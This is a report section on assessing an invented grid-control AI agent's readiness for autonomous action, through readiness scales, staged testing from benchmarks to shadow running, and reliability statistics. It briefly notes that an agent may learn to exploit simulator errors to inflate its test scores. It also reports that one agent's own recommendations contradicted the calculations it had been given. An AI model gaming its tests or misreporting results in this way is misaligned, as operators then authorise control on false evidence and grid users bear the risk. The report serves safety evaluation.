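Sauser and colleagues combine both sets of levels into a *system readiness level* between 0 and 1. They divide every level by 9, so that level 9 becomes 1 and level 3 becomes ⅓. An unconnected pair gets 0, and each part's connection to itself counts as 1. The score for part *i* is then

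SRLᵢ = (IRLᵢ₁ × TRL₁ + IRLᵢ₂ × TRL₂ + …) / nᵢ

where TRL is the technology level of each part, IRL is the integration level of each connection, and nᵢ is the number of parts that *i* connects to, counting itself. The system's score is the average over all the parts.

The calculation below uses illustrative levels for the agent in its present role as an adviser. The agent, the power-flow program and the maintenance records have all been in daily use for a year, so each has technology level 9. The agent's connection to the power-flow program is at level 9, and its connection to the maintenance records is at level 3. The last column adds two more proven data sources, each with a level 9 connection to the agent.

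| Part | Score with three parts | Score with five parts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | (1 + 1 + ⅓) / 3 = 0.78 | (1 + 1 + ⅓ + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.87 |
| Power-flow program | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 | 1 |
| Maintenance records | (1 + ⅓) / 2 = 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Weather feed | Not included | 1 |
| Measurement feed | Not included | 1 |
| **Whole system** | **0.81** | **0.91** |

In Sauser and colleagues' provisional ranges, a score of 0.81 falls in the production phase and 0.91 in operations, the last phase. The operator added 0.10 to the score by listing two reliable data feeds. The faulty connection is still at level 3, and the agent will still overload line B the next time a crew lowers that line's limit.

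Sauser and colleagues warn against relying on the average alone. Their example is a naval system with 20 parts and an overall score of 0.76. One part had technology level 9 but scored only 0.58 because both its connections were at level 5. Someone who read the agent's scores part by part would likewise notice the 0.67 and look into it, but a board paper is likely to contain only the average.

### Why ranks can't be multiplied

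In a conference talk, *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, the systems engineer Edouard Kujawski (2010) criticized how the score is calculated. His example had three technologies at levels 9, 6 and 6, with one connection at level 1 and another at level 7. The system scored 0.52. Adding a perfect connection between the two parts that had not been connected raised the score to 0.58, although the level 1 connection still barely existed. One part scored 0.73, more than the 0.67 its own technology level was worth.

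The averaging could perhaps be repaired, but Kujawski (2013) raises a more basic objection in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*. Readiness levels are ranks, so the step from level 6 to level 7 need not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4. Kujawski therefore calls matrix operations on such numbers "meaningless".

Suppose one design has parts at readiness levels 9 and 4, which average 6.5, and another has two parts at level 6, which average 6. The first design seems readier. Now suppose level 4 counts as 2 because it is much further from a finished product than its number suggests. The levels are still in the same order, but the first design's average drops to 5.5 and the second seems readier. Since the scale gives no reason to prefer either numbering, the averages can't settle which design is ahead.

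Kujawski recommends reporting how many parts and connections are at each level, or just the lowest level among the parts and the lowest among the connections. For the agent, the lowest technology level is 9 and the lowest integration level is 3, so a reviewer can see immediately that the problem is integration.

Sauser replied, in an email that Kujawski showed in the talk, that the score was working well for customers as a management tool. In their paper, Sauser and colleagues compare the score to a student's grade average, which also turns ranks into numbers. They accept that it can't be used to compare different systems, and that such measures had been developed faster than they were tested in the field. At least one company, the tractor maker John Deere, gave up on the score. Its engineers told Olechowski and colleagues that they had started the calculation and "it didn't work".

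Kujawski's argument is stronger, at least for decisions about authority. An average lets a high score on one component offset a low score on another, but in a tightly coupled grid, a reliable weather feed can't make up for a wrong line limit.

### People, range of use and the operator itself

A system can work as designed and still be unfit for the people who use it. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2022) describes an Army system whose engineers had not considered how much its performance depended on its users. In September 2021, the American National Standards Institute approved a scale of nine *human readiness levels*, ANSI/HFES 400-2021, to catch such problems earlier. *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) describes its three phases. At levels 1 to 3, developers study the users and write requirements for them. At levels 4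 to 6, they try out designs with users, first on parts of the task and then in a realistic simulation or the real setting. Levels 7 to 9 cover testing and use in operation. At level 9, people have used the system successfully "across the operational envelope", the full range of conditions it is meant for, while someone systematically monitored their performance.

Yalim and Handley propose that an AI system should pass both a technical and a human test at every level. Their example is a model that ranks maintenance jobs for staff to review, so it shows how to apply the scale to advice more than to unsupervised action. The standard defines the levels but provides no process for producing the data to score them, as Handley (2025) notes in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)*.

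A single readiness score also doesn't show how wide a range of uses it covers. *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020), written for the European Commission, plots readiness on one axis and generality on the other. Driverless trains were ready for some underground lines and airports but not for railways in general, so a single level for "driverless trains" would have been wrong for one or the other. The paper's ratings of particular AI technologies are now out of date, but the chart is still useful. The invented agent might get a 9 for advice on small generator changes, a 6 for switching plans and a 3 for restoring power after a blackout. A vendor selling it for all three uses would probably quote only the 9, which would overstate its readiness for the other two.

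None of these scales rates the organisation that will run the system. The US government's Idaho National Laboratory has a free self-assessment for that purpose, aimed at grid operators of every size. In Idaho National Laboratory's *COGNITO*, the operator works through five steps:

1. It scores the maturity of its own operations from 1 to 5 and looks for gaps that AI might fill.
2. It matches those gaps to uses of AI from a catalogue.
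3. It calculates a risk score from 1 to 45, then examines its data, budget, staff, compliance and objectives.
4. It describes exactly what it will build or buy and how it will measure success.
5. It chooses safeguards, such as manual override, a safe state to fall back to, and tests for each update of the model.

The catalogue sorts uses by their possible consequences and by whether the technology is "Ready Now", "Emerging" or "Future State". The laboratory's newer description, *Cognito*, uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the term doesn't imply that the description covers only very advanced systems.

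COGNITO could reveal a weakness that no test of the agent would. If the invented operator gave its maintenance records a 2 out of 5 because crews often enter changes hours late, even a perfect agent would plan with outdated limits. But the assessment relies on the operator to describe itself honestly. The laboratory also considers the first two steps and the risk score enough for an early decision on whether to go ahead. That may be true for an advisory tool, but the decision on an agent that acts should wait until the operator has answered the questions on override and safe states in step 5.

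### The agent on three scales

Suppose the agent has advised dispatchers for a year and its developers replaced the language model last month. The operator has written requirements for how dispatchers should take over from the agent but has not tested them. The next table gives the agent's scores as an adviser and as a system that changes generator output by itself.

| Scale | As an adviser | Acting alone | Reason |
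|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's technology levels | 9 | 5 | It has a year of successful use, but only as an adviser |
| Lavin and colleagues' machine-learning levels | 7 at most | 7 at most | The new model sends the whole system back |
| Human readiness levels | 8 | 3 | Dispatchers use it daily, but nobody monitors how well they catch its errors, and the takeover exists only on paper |

The 5 in the first row comes from a flowchart in NASA's systems engineering handbook, which Olechowski and colleagues reproduce. A unit keeps level 9 only if its configuration and environment stay the same. If only the configuration changes, it drops to level 5. Connecting the agent to the gateway changes its configuration, so the agent's record as an adviser doesn't carry over.

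NASA warns project teams that a supposedly new technology is sometimes an old system placed in a different architecture and environment. Knight Capital's old trading function was such a case. By NASA's flowchart, it no longer qualified for level 9 once the firm changed the code around it.

The managers could truthfully tell their board that the agent is at level 9, but a reviewer who heard only that number would not learn that the agent is at level 3 for the human side of its intended job.

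### What a high level leaves out

A high readiness level is good evidence that a system worked in a stated environment. How far an error would spread depends mostly on the network around the system, which the technology scales don't measure. On a maintenance day, opening the breaker beside line A fails the wrong-action test however mature the agent is. The day before the DynamoDB outage, the AWS programs that caused it would have fitted NASA's description of level 9. Integration levels are a little more relevant because they cover the connections between parts. But they rate how well a connection carries data, and even a perfect connection will pass on a wrong number.

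If the operator applies NASA's flowchart strictly, the agent loses its level 9 rating whenever its language model is updated. In practice, the rule may be less strict, since someone at NASA told Olechowski and colleagues that the agency was still considering whether a whole vehicle loses its level when one part changes. Lavin and colleagues have a definite rule, but following it can take up much of the time between updates. Suppose the vendor releases a new model every eight weeks and repeating levels 7 and 8 takes six. An agent that always ran the newest model would be at level 9 for only two weeks in eight. The operator can avoid this by keeping the old version in service while testing the new one, provided the contract stops the vendor from withdrawing the old version early.

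A readiness score also provides little evidence about how a system will perform in conditions that haven't yet occurred. NASA's level 8 requires tests for the "intended operational environment", but the developers define that environment and may leave out an ice storm, for example. Human readiness level 9 is stricter because it covers the full range of conditions, though a grid may take many years to go through them all. Lavin and colleagues concede that no one can fully anticipate problems with real-world data, so they put great weight on monitoring after deployment.

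An operator can make a readiness score much harder to misread by writing the conditions it applies to next to it. "Level 9" would become "level 9 for advice on generator changes, in mild weather with all lines in service, using the model installed in March". Anyone who wants the agent to act alone in a storm can then see that the score doesn't apply.

### What the scales are good for

Defenders of readiness levels can fairly reply that NASA wanted a common language for researchers and mission planners, and that nobody designed the levels to predict accidents. Lavin and colleagues say much of the value of their version comes from the transitions between levels, when a team has to show its work to outsiders. The Department of Defense, in guidance quoted by Sauser and colleagues, warns that a readiness assessment should not be the only way of finding technology risks.

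Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 US defence programmes. Those whose technologies had reached level 7 when system development began finished almost on time and on budget. The others ran 20 months late on average, and their development costs grew by 32%. Easier projects probably reach level 7 sooner, so maturity may not explain the whole difference. Another study they cite found no significant link between holding a formal readiness assessment and the quality or performance of the programme. Together, these results suggest that mature technology helps projects, but that scoring its maturity may add little. Neither study provides evidence about accidents once a system is in use.

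Olechowski and colleagues interviewed staff at seven organisations, including NASA, BP and Google, and identified 15 problems with using readiness scales. A later survey of practitioners, reported in *Technology readiness levels* (Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues, 2020), found that the most critical problems concerned system complexity, including connections between parts and the readiness of the whole. The scales are therefore weakest at assessing complex systems, which is where a grid operator most needs help.

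A readiness score also depends on who assigns it. The people who know a technology best are often those who built it, and an engineering manager at John Deere said that whoever favours a technology "will interpret the TRL higher than everybody else". The operator in the invented example should have someone outside the agent's team score it. A low score is enough reason to refuse the agent authority, but a high score should only let it move on to the next test.

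The operator also needs to decide beforehand what happens if a part misses its required level. At BP, proceeding anyway requires 15 signatures, including those of independent verifiers. Most of the other organisations had no formal procedure, which leaves the decision to whoever is under the most pressure to finish.

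## Testing before the AI touches the live system

An operator can test an AI system in five ways before giving it any control. It can set benchmark tasks, run the system in a simulator, replay past events to it, connect it to real equipment, and finally use *shadow running*, where the system receives live data and its intended actions are recorded but not carried out. Each test includes something real that the earlier ones left out, and usually costs more, so it makes sense to fix the problems found in cheaper tests before running more expensive ones. The table gives examples for the invented agent.

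| Test | What is real, apart from the agent | A fault it can find | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | Nothing | The agent leaves out part of a load it was asked to connect | It solves the tasks but can't cope with the operator's own records |
| Simulator | The layout of the grid | A switching plan breaks a limit on the way to a safe final state | The simulator has a wrong relay setting, so an unsafe plan looks safe |
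| Replay of past events | Measurements and records from a past day | The agent ignores a limit that a crew lowered that morning | Its first action would have changed the rest of the day |
| Hardware in the loop | The gateway, some relays and the links between them | It assumes a breaker is open because it sent the command | Equipment outside the laboratory reacts differently |
| Shadow running | Everything except the agent's actions | Maintenance data reach it hours late on busy days | It overcorrects after its own mistakes |

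### Benchmark tasks and the Oak Ridge study

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with answers that testers can check. It is easy to repeat, but a good score means little if the tasks are easier than the job. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles, 2026) surveyed five AI agents built for power grids. Their developers had mostly tested them with simple requests, on grids of at most 300 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect). The lines in one agent's test grids had unlimited capacity, so they could never overload. Even a perfect score on those grids would be no evidence that an agent can relieve an overload.

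The study, led from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, set harder tasks on grids that could become congested. Tsybina and colleagues built a typical agent from the parts that published agents had in common. They graded each task by the number of operations it needed, each using the result of the one before. At Level 1, the agent had to find every bus that could take a new load of 100 MW. At Level 3, it had to add a load and test whether the grid nearby could survive the loss of any single line, generator or load. At Level 6, it had to test every pair of losses and suggest remedies. They planned 480 runs, with ten attempts at each combination of two vendors' models, six levels and four grid sizes from 100 to 100,000 buses.

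The models gave correct answers only at Levels 1 and 2 on the two smaller grids, which had 100 and 1,000 buses. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in all 40 of its attempts there. DeepSeek's V4 Pro succeeded in all 20 at Level 2 but only 10 of 20 at Level 1. In total, 70 of the 480 planned runs succeeded.

Much of the trouble came from the software around the models:

- **Wrong answers from storage.** The new load at Level 1 also needed some reactive power, which affects voltage. In the ten failed attempts, the DeepSeek agent left this out, noticed the omission and tried again. But the program that stored earlier results ignored reactive power when it compared requests, so it treated the corrected request as a repeat and returned the old answers.
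- **Slow code on large grids.** The program copied the whole network each time it tested a location, and the work grew with roughly the square of the grid's size. A grid ten times larger therefore needed about 100 times the work. The program also sent the model a list of every network element, which was more text than the model could take in at once.
- **Missing tools.** From Level 3 up, the agent lacked the functions it needed. The OpenAI version used up to 100,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) exploring the grid at Level 3, and never asked the power-flow program to test a single failure.

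The developers have since fixed the slow code and the oversized list. The newer version responds to Level 1 and 2 tasks on the 10,000-bus grid, but they haven't yet published its scores. It still runs out of memory at 100,000 buses.

These scores are not necessarily the limit of what AI can do on a grid, because OpenAI has since released stronger models and the study did not test agents that ran on Anthropic's or Google's models. A better model might write the missing functions itself, but it would not repair the storage fault, and an operator authorises the whole system, including its faults. The agent's explanations are also a concern. With both models, when the agent added its own recommendations, such as the cheapest option, they did not match the power-flow program's numbers, even when the calculations were right.

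The tasks were also planning studies, which a planner can rerun a week later. The hypothetical agent may act only in the first 8 minutes of an overload, and each of DeepSeek's failed Level 3 attempts took 5 to 7 minutes, which is most of that time.

A benchmark's scoring can also mislead. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested how closely models reproduce what controllers say over the radio. The models reliably copied the form of this speech but fell short on its operational content. An instruction in perfect radio language with the wrong altitude would score well if only similar wording counted, so the researchers also scored seven operational qualities and checked the scoring against experts.

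### Simulators and the power-network competitions

In a simulator, the agent's actions affect what happens next, so testers can watch a whole sequence of decisions. They can also create emergencies that nobody would risk on a real grid. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) put language models in charge of small drones in simulated traffic. A model with no special training for the task had a high rate of near-collisions, a problem that a written test of aviation knowledge could easily have missed. Training on decisions that people had labelled made it safer.

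The best-known simulator tests for grids were the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which the French grid operator RTE began in 2019. Entrants' programs ran a simulated grid in five-minute steps, largely by switching, and tried to avoid a blackout. In 2020, one track added an opponent that disconnected lines. The best programs kept grids running when doing nothing led to a blackout, which helped show that software could find useful switching plans. In 2021, the organisers also began to score whether a program warned a human operator before it failed. This scoring is closer to what a control room needs, because a warning gives dispatchers a chance to take over.

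RTE's simulator calculated a series of steady states. If a line stayed overloaded for too long, it disconnected and its power moved to other lines, much as in the example of lines A, B and C. But the simulator didn't represent the rapid voltage changes and oscillations between those states, so a program could win the competition without being tested on the kind of failure that blacked out Spain and Portugal in 2025. Researchers still use the simulator, but the competitions did not lead directly to unsupervised control of real grids. At TenneT, which uses GridOptions, people still do the switching.

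### An examination for air traffic agents

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has tested AI agents on an exam designed for people. Trainee controllers at NATS take a five-month basic course that follows the UK aviation regulator's requirements. They practise on about 30 simulator exercises and then take exercises they haven't seen before. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptation of the course for software, called Machine Basic Training.

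The course measures 39 objectives through practical work, such as spotting when two aircraft will come too close. After 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, the team chose four areas to grade: safety, controlling, planning, and coordination with neighbouring sectors (the blocks of airspace divided between controllers). An agent controls simulated traffic in three hidden exercises of 30 minutes each. An instructor watches, grades each area on a four-point scale and writes down the reasons. A separate assessor then reads all the reports and decides whether each area is satisfactory, and the agent has to pass all four.

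This method depends on instructors agreeing about what they see. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between two instructors' scores was 0.59, where 1 means they put the runs in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. Both figures were far above those from randomly shuffled scores, and the instructors were as consistent about agents as about people. But a correlation of 0.59 still leaves plenty of room for disagreement, so one instructor's grade for one run is weak evidence, and the written reasons and the separate assessor are important.

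The team tested two agents, neither of which is a language model. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient flight paths that meet safety constraints.

| Agent and exam date | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four areas |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

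In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by the air navigation industry's trade body, CANSO, NATS researcher Richard Cannon said the main problem in the first round was processing power. The team had limited how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. That may explain the result, but an agent that can't plan well at that speed isn't ready to control traffic.

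The safety grades are the most useful result for other industries. Aircraft in this airspace must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and the assessor's written comments include no breach by either agent. Both agents would therefore have received full marks on a test that counted only violations. But controllers also learn to *ensure* separation by giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows or a pilot responds slowly. In the comments on Hawk, the assessor listed one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

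The operator in the invented example could set the same standard for its agent. To count as safe, an action would have to leave the lines within their limits even if the agent stopped working immediately afterwards. An agent that often relied on its next action to complete the previous one would fail, even if no line had ever overloaded.

Controllers who watched the agents later in the project also frequently judged that both Hawk and Falcon fell short of good controlling. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while the agents handled simulated traffic. The display highlighted the aircraft that had influenced each decision. Controllers could see, for example, that Hawk was taking into account the risk of one aircraft catching up with another when their speeds differed by only 12 knots.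 Falcon displayed its complete plans, but the controllers found them harder to follow than Hawk's simpler behaviour. More information about an agent's reasoning doesn't necessarily help someone judging it in real time.

A human trainee who passed this exam would have qualified only for more advanced training. The machine version is also easier in some ways, because it leaves out radio communication, fixes the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance and lets testers switch off the wind. The exam is still a better model for the grid operator than a benchmark, because people who know the job decide what counts as doing it well.

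### Checking the simulator itself

Bluebird's exam runs in a *digital twin*, a simulator kept up to date with data from the real system it models. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how the twin draws on records of more than 20 million flights. Someone has to test such a twin before anyone relies on the tests run in it.

Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, set out how to do this in layers:

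1. They compare the data with the real world. In one common error, the records show "descend now" when the controller said "descend when ready", so a simulated aircraft would start down too early.
2. They replay the data in the twin and compare the result with the original. This reveals errors that come from simplifying, such as storing positions only every six seconds.
3. They have the twin predict where aircraft will go, and compare the predictions with the replay.
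4. They check that information passes correctly between the twin and the AI agents.

If a simulated aircraft ends up in the wrong place, the layers help engineers find out whether the data, the simplification or the prediction caused the error.

For the exam exercises, the team fed the twin the instructions that human trainees had given on the college's own simulator and compared its flight paths with the simulator's. Instructors advised that errors of up to 2.5 nautical miles horizontally or 500 feet vertically were unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict. In the three exercises, 100%, 97.9% and 92.1% of aircraft stayed within those limits. The team checked the rest by hand to make sure their errors neither created nor removed a conflict.

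Predicting real flights is harder, because controllers don't know an aircraft's weight or exactly how its pilot will fly. Pepper and colleagues tested the twin on one week of Boeing 737-800 descents. Its average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for the standard industry model. An error of that size lasting two minutes would still put the aircraft more than 1,100 feet from its predicted height, which is more than the minimum vertical separation.

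The twin therefore also generates a range of possible flight paths, and the team checks whether the range is realistic. If the twin is well calibrated, the real aircraft should stay inside the 95% range about 95% of the time. The share of 737-800 descents completed within any given time differed by at most 16 percentage points between the twin and real flights. No regulator has set a threshold for how small that difference must be. Keane and colleagues require the twin's average predictions to beat the industry model, but say they don't yet claim to have assured the twin for its intended use.

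A grid operator can use this method. Each time dispatchers switch a line or change a generator's output, engineers can compare the power flows the twin predicted with the measured flows. After a few months, they would know how accurately the twin predicts the effects of ordinary actions.

### Why accuracy on normal days says little about a cascade

A twin that passes this check may still be badly wrong during a cascade, partly because some parts of the model play no role until something goes wrong. For example, if the twin has the wrong setting for the relay that protects line B, the error won't affect its predictions until B overloads.

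Small errors can also have large effects near a limit. Suppose the twin predicts power flows to within 1%, which is very accurate. After a failure, it predicts that line C will carry 1,145 MW, just below the 1,150 MW that C can carry for 20 minutes. The real flow is 1% higher, about 1,156 MW. Line C therefore disconnects on the real grid, while in the twin it stays in service and the cascade stops. From then on, the twin's predictions are based on a grid that still includes line C.

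Such errors build up during a cascade because each stage starts from the result of the previous one. If the twin predicts each stage correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will get five stages in a row right only 77% of the time.

The data usually come from normal operation. Bluebird's team deliberately excludes flights in an emergency, so testers still have to set up radio failures and losses of cabin pressure by hand. The twin's model of real aircraft was trained on flights between July and September 2019, and the week used to test the descents was also in July 2019. These choices are reasonable for a first version, but they provide little evidence about flights in a winter storm.

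To address these problems, grid engineers can reconstruct past disturbances, including some from other countries, and check whether the twin reproduces the events in the right order. They can also vary the relay settings and line limits they are least sure of, and reject any action that is unsafe under any of the values they try. Keane and colleagues also suggest defining the conditions in which the twin has proved accurate, so that it can alert an agent when its predictions are no longer reliable. The invented operator's gateway could block the agent in response to that alert.

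Where possible, engineers should test an agent in a different simulator from the one it trained in. The agent may have learned to exploit errors in the training simulator, which would raise its score in any test run there. Keane and colleagues assume for now that engineers can assure the digital twin and the agents separately, but accept that the two might behave unexpectedly together.

### Replaying past events

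A replay gives the agent real data, including the gaps and contradictions that simulated data usually lack. The operator in the invented example could replay the morning when the crew lowered line B's limit, and every other day in the past five years when a line disconnected unexpectedly. The replays would show whether the agent noticed the danger and what it would have done first.

In a replay of a past incident, the agent should get only the information that was available to dispatchers at the time. Historical records are often cleaner than live ones because somebody has corrected them since. If a crew reported a lower limit at 9 a.m. and a clerk entered it at noon, the replay should show the old limit until noon. Similarly, agents in Bluebird's digital twin see the wind forecast but not the wind that moves the aircraft. A language model's training data may include the investigation report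 on a famous incident, which would reveal the outcome. Little-known incidents from the operator's own files are a fairer test.

A replay stops being reliable as soon as the agent does something different from the people in the recording. If dispatchers raised a generator's output at 10:05 and the agent would have opened a breaker instead, the later measurements don't show what opening the breaker would have done. Bluebird's twin handles this by simulating the aircraft in the agent's sector, which follow the agent's instructions, and replaying the recorded paths of aircraft elsewhere.

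This lets testers see how the agent's own traffic responds, but the recorded aircraft in neighbouring sectors can't react. If the agent sends an aircraft into one of those sectors at the wrong height, a real controller would move others out of the way, but the recorded aircraft fly on. The twin also lets people control neighbouring sectors, which helps with this. In *Aerospace America*, Karp and Iannotta describe early trials in which an agent handled past traffic over London between 20,000 and 30,000 feet while human controllers directed the traffic above it. The Turing Institute called the results promising. The controllers also found mistakes in the twin, such as aircraft arriving from unrealistic directions.

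### Connecting real equipment

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect real devices to a simulator that runs at the speed of the real grid. The simulator sends a relay the currents and voltages it would measure, the relay responds as it would in service, and the simulator calculates what happens next. The gateway is the most important device to include when testing the invented agent, because everything the agent does will pass through it.

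Such a test can find timing and communication faults that a software-only test might miss. Engineers can delay a measurement by two minutes, send the same command twice, or jam a breaker closed after the agent orders it to open. They can then see whether the gateway avoids acting on old data and whether the agent checks the breaker's measured position. Keane and colleagues list similar checks for the link between Bluebird's twin and its agents, including lost and duplicated messages. Ideally, a reply should arrive within one radar update, or about six seconds.

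A laboratory can hold only a small part of a grid. The simulator still represents the rest, so a mistake in its model of a distant power station will affect this test as much as the earlier ones. The laboratory's devices are also likely to be in better condition than those in service, some of which may be decades old and have settings that nobody has checked recently.

### Shadow running

During shadow running, the agent works with the live system's messy data for the first time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case about a hypothetical Bluebird trial, points out that radar feeds and flight plans may be late, noisy or missing, and that the agent and the controller may both fail to notice. An operator can find out how often this happens and how the agent responds. The operator can also connect the gateway with its final output switched off and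 count how many proposals the gateway would have refused.

But shadow running can't show how the grid would have responded to the agent's actions. The grid's next state depends on its present state, the action someone takes, and outside events such as the weather. If the agent proposes one action and the dispatcher takes a different one, the measurements show only the result of the dispatcher's action. An engineer can only calculate what the agent's action would have done, which means going back to a simulator and its errors.

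Each action an agent took in live control would move the grid further from the conditions it saw in shadow running. Suppose each of its generator changes would reduce the load on line A by 10 MW less than it expects. During shadow running, the dispatcher deals with the overload properly, so the agent always makes its next proposal from a well-run grid. If the agent were in control, it would find line A still overloaded. It might then make a small correction, or overreact and overload line B. A year of shadow running wouldn't show which, because the agent would never have had to deal with the results of its own actions. Nor would it show how power station owners, neighbouring operators or other AI systems would react to those actions.

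Agreement with dispatchers is a poor overall score because most hours on a grid are uneventful, and an agent that always proposed doing nothing would agree with them most of the time. When the agent and the dispatchers disagree, either may be right. Reviewers learn more by examining each disagreement, running both actions in the digital twin, and asking experienced dispatchers to judge them without knowing which was the agent's.

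For 2026, Bluebird's partners planned what Keane and colleagues call the world's first live shadow trial of a sector of airspace. Karp and Iannotta describe a design in which live flight data would leave the control centre through a one-way link, so nothing could get back in. The agent would direct digital copies of the aircraft, and researchers would compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty. The trial would go further than ordinary shadow running because the agent's instructions would move the copies, but the digital twin would still have to predict how each aircraft responds. NATS's March project update, *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026), reports no trial result, and none appears to have been published by early December.

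The invented operator has a kind of evidence that Bluebird lacks, because its dispatchers have spent a year approving some of the agent's proposals and carrying them out on the real grid. Where they made no changes, the records show how the grid responded to the agent's own choice. Engineers can compare the power flows the agent predicted with those that followed, and see what it proposed next. These cases are a favourable sample, because dispatchers rejected the proposals that looked dangerous and few of the cases will come from storms. But they are the only direct evidence of what happens after the agent's proposals are carried out unchanged, and the operator can collect more of it while still requiring dispatchers' approval.

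## How much error-free operation is enough

Suppose the tests go well and the agent works for months without a harmful mistake. Management will ask how long this must continue before the record justifies letting the agent act alone. The required period is simple to calculate, but it is usually longer than people expect, and the operator's situation lengthens it further.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that any one act does harm. Assume for now that p is the same for every act and that the result of one act has no bearing on the next. The chance that n acts in a row are all harmless is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a long clean run unlikely, so a long clean run is evidence against a large p. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

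(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*.

Suppose the operator requires that fewer than one in 10,000 of the agent's acts cause harm (an illustrative target). The agent then needs about 30,000 clean acts, which takes 750 days at 40 a day, or just over two years. If the operating envelope allows only two acts a day, it takes 41 years.

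One harmful act raises the requirement from 30,000 acts to about 47,000, and a second raises it to about 63,000. The agent's year as an adviser doesn't count as 14,600 clean acts, because dispatchers rejected some of its proposals, and every rejected proposal that would have done harm counts as a failure.

A target of one harmful act in 10,000 isn't very strict, since an agent that acts 40 times a day would still do harm about every 250 days. To show that an agent does harm less than once in ten years, the operator needs 30 years without a harmful act, however busy the agent is. A busier agent produces evidence faster, but it also has to meet a lower failure rate per act.

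### What the count takes for granted

The rule assumes trials are independent. But 40 acts on the same day share the same weather, network and maintenance records, and if a clerk forgets to enter a lowered limit, all of them may be wrong. In the extreme case, a day's acts all succeed or fail together, so 30,000 acts amount to only 750 trials, and the operator could claim only that fewer than one day in 250 goes wrong. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, account for this dependence by adding a second unknown, the chance that a program fails again right after a failure. An assessor can then check how much a claim depends on assuming independence.

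The rule also assumes stable conditions. Two years might include only ten days of extreme heat, during which the system acts 400 times. Even if all 400 actions were error-free, the upper bound on the error rate for such days would be about 1 in 130. The grid also changes somewhat during the count as demand grows and lines open or close.

Finally, the system has to stay the same. If the operator installs a new language model every eight weeks, the agent completes 2,240 acts between changes, enough for a bound of about 1 in 750. As long as the operator keeps updating on that schedule, the agent's record with its current model can never support a tighter bound. The old record still has some value, since the tools and the gateway haven't changed. But a new model can be better on average and worse at a particular job, and the rule of three can't be used to decide how much of the old record to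 keep.

### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software whose probability of failure must be no higher than one in ten million to one in a billion on missions of one to ten hours. By the rule of three, showing a failure probability of one in a billion for a one-hour mission takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 340 years.

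Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also rejected two ways around the problem. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, also need too much testing. The other approach is to have several teams write the same program separately and multiply the versions' failure rates together, but that works only if the versions fail independently, which nobody can demonstrate at these levels of reliability.

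Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argue that the most critical uses often require more dependability than engineers can achieve, and even more often require more than they can demonstrate. A system may therefore be as safe as its owner hopes even though no one can show it. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the levels of reliability that science can support as "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to show that way.

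The best-known example comes from driverless cars. Americans suffered about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a driverless car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. *Driving to Safety*, the RAND study by Kalra and Paddock behind the figure, found that some claims would take hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate. It concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before they went on sale.

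In an exchange on a safety engineers' mailing list, Jones (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2025) complained that the calculation rested on simplistic assumptions. Strigini (2025) agreed that it assumes the car and its use don't change, but defended the conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is distance driven without an accident. That condition matters for the grid operator too, because the operator can collect other kinds of evidence.

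### What driverless taxis can now show

When RAND published its study in 2016, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They cover millions of miles each week, so they have almost certainly passed 275 million.

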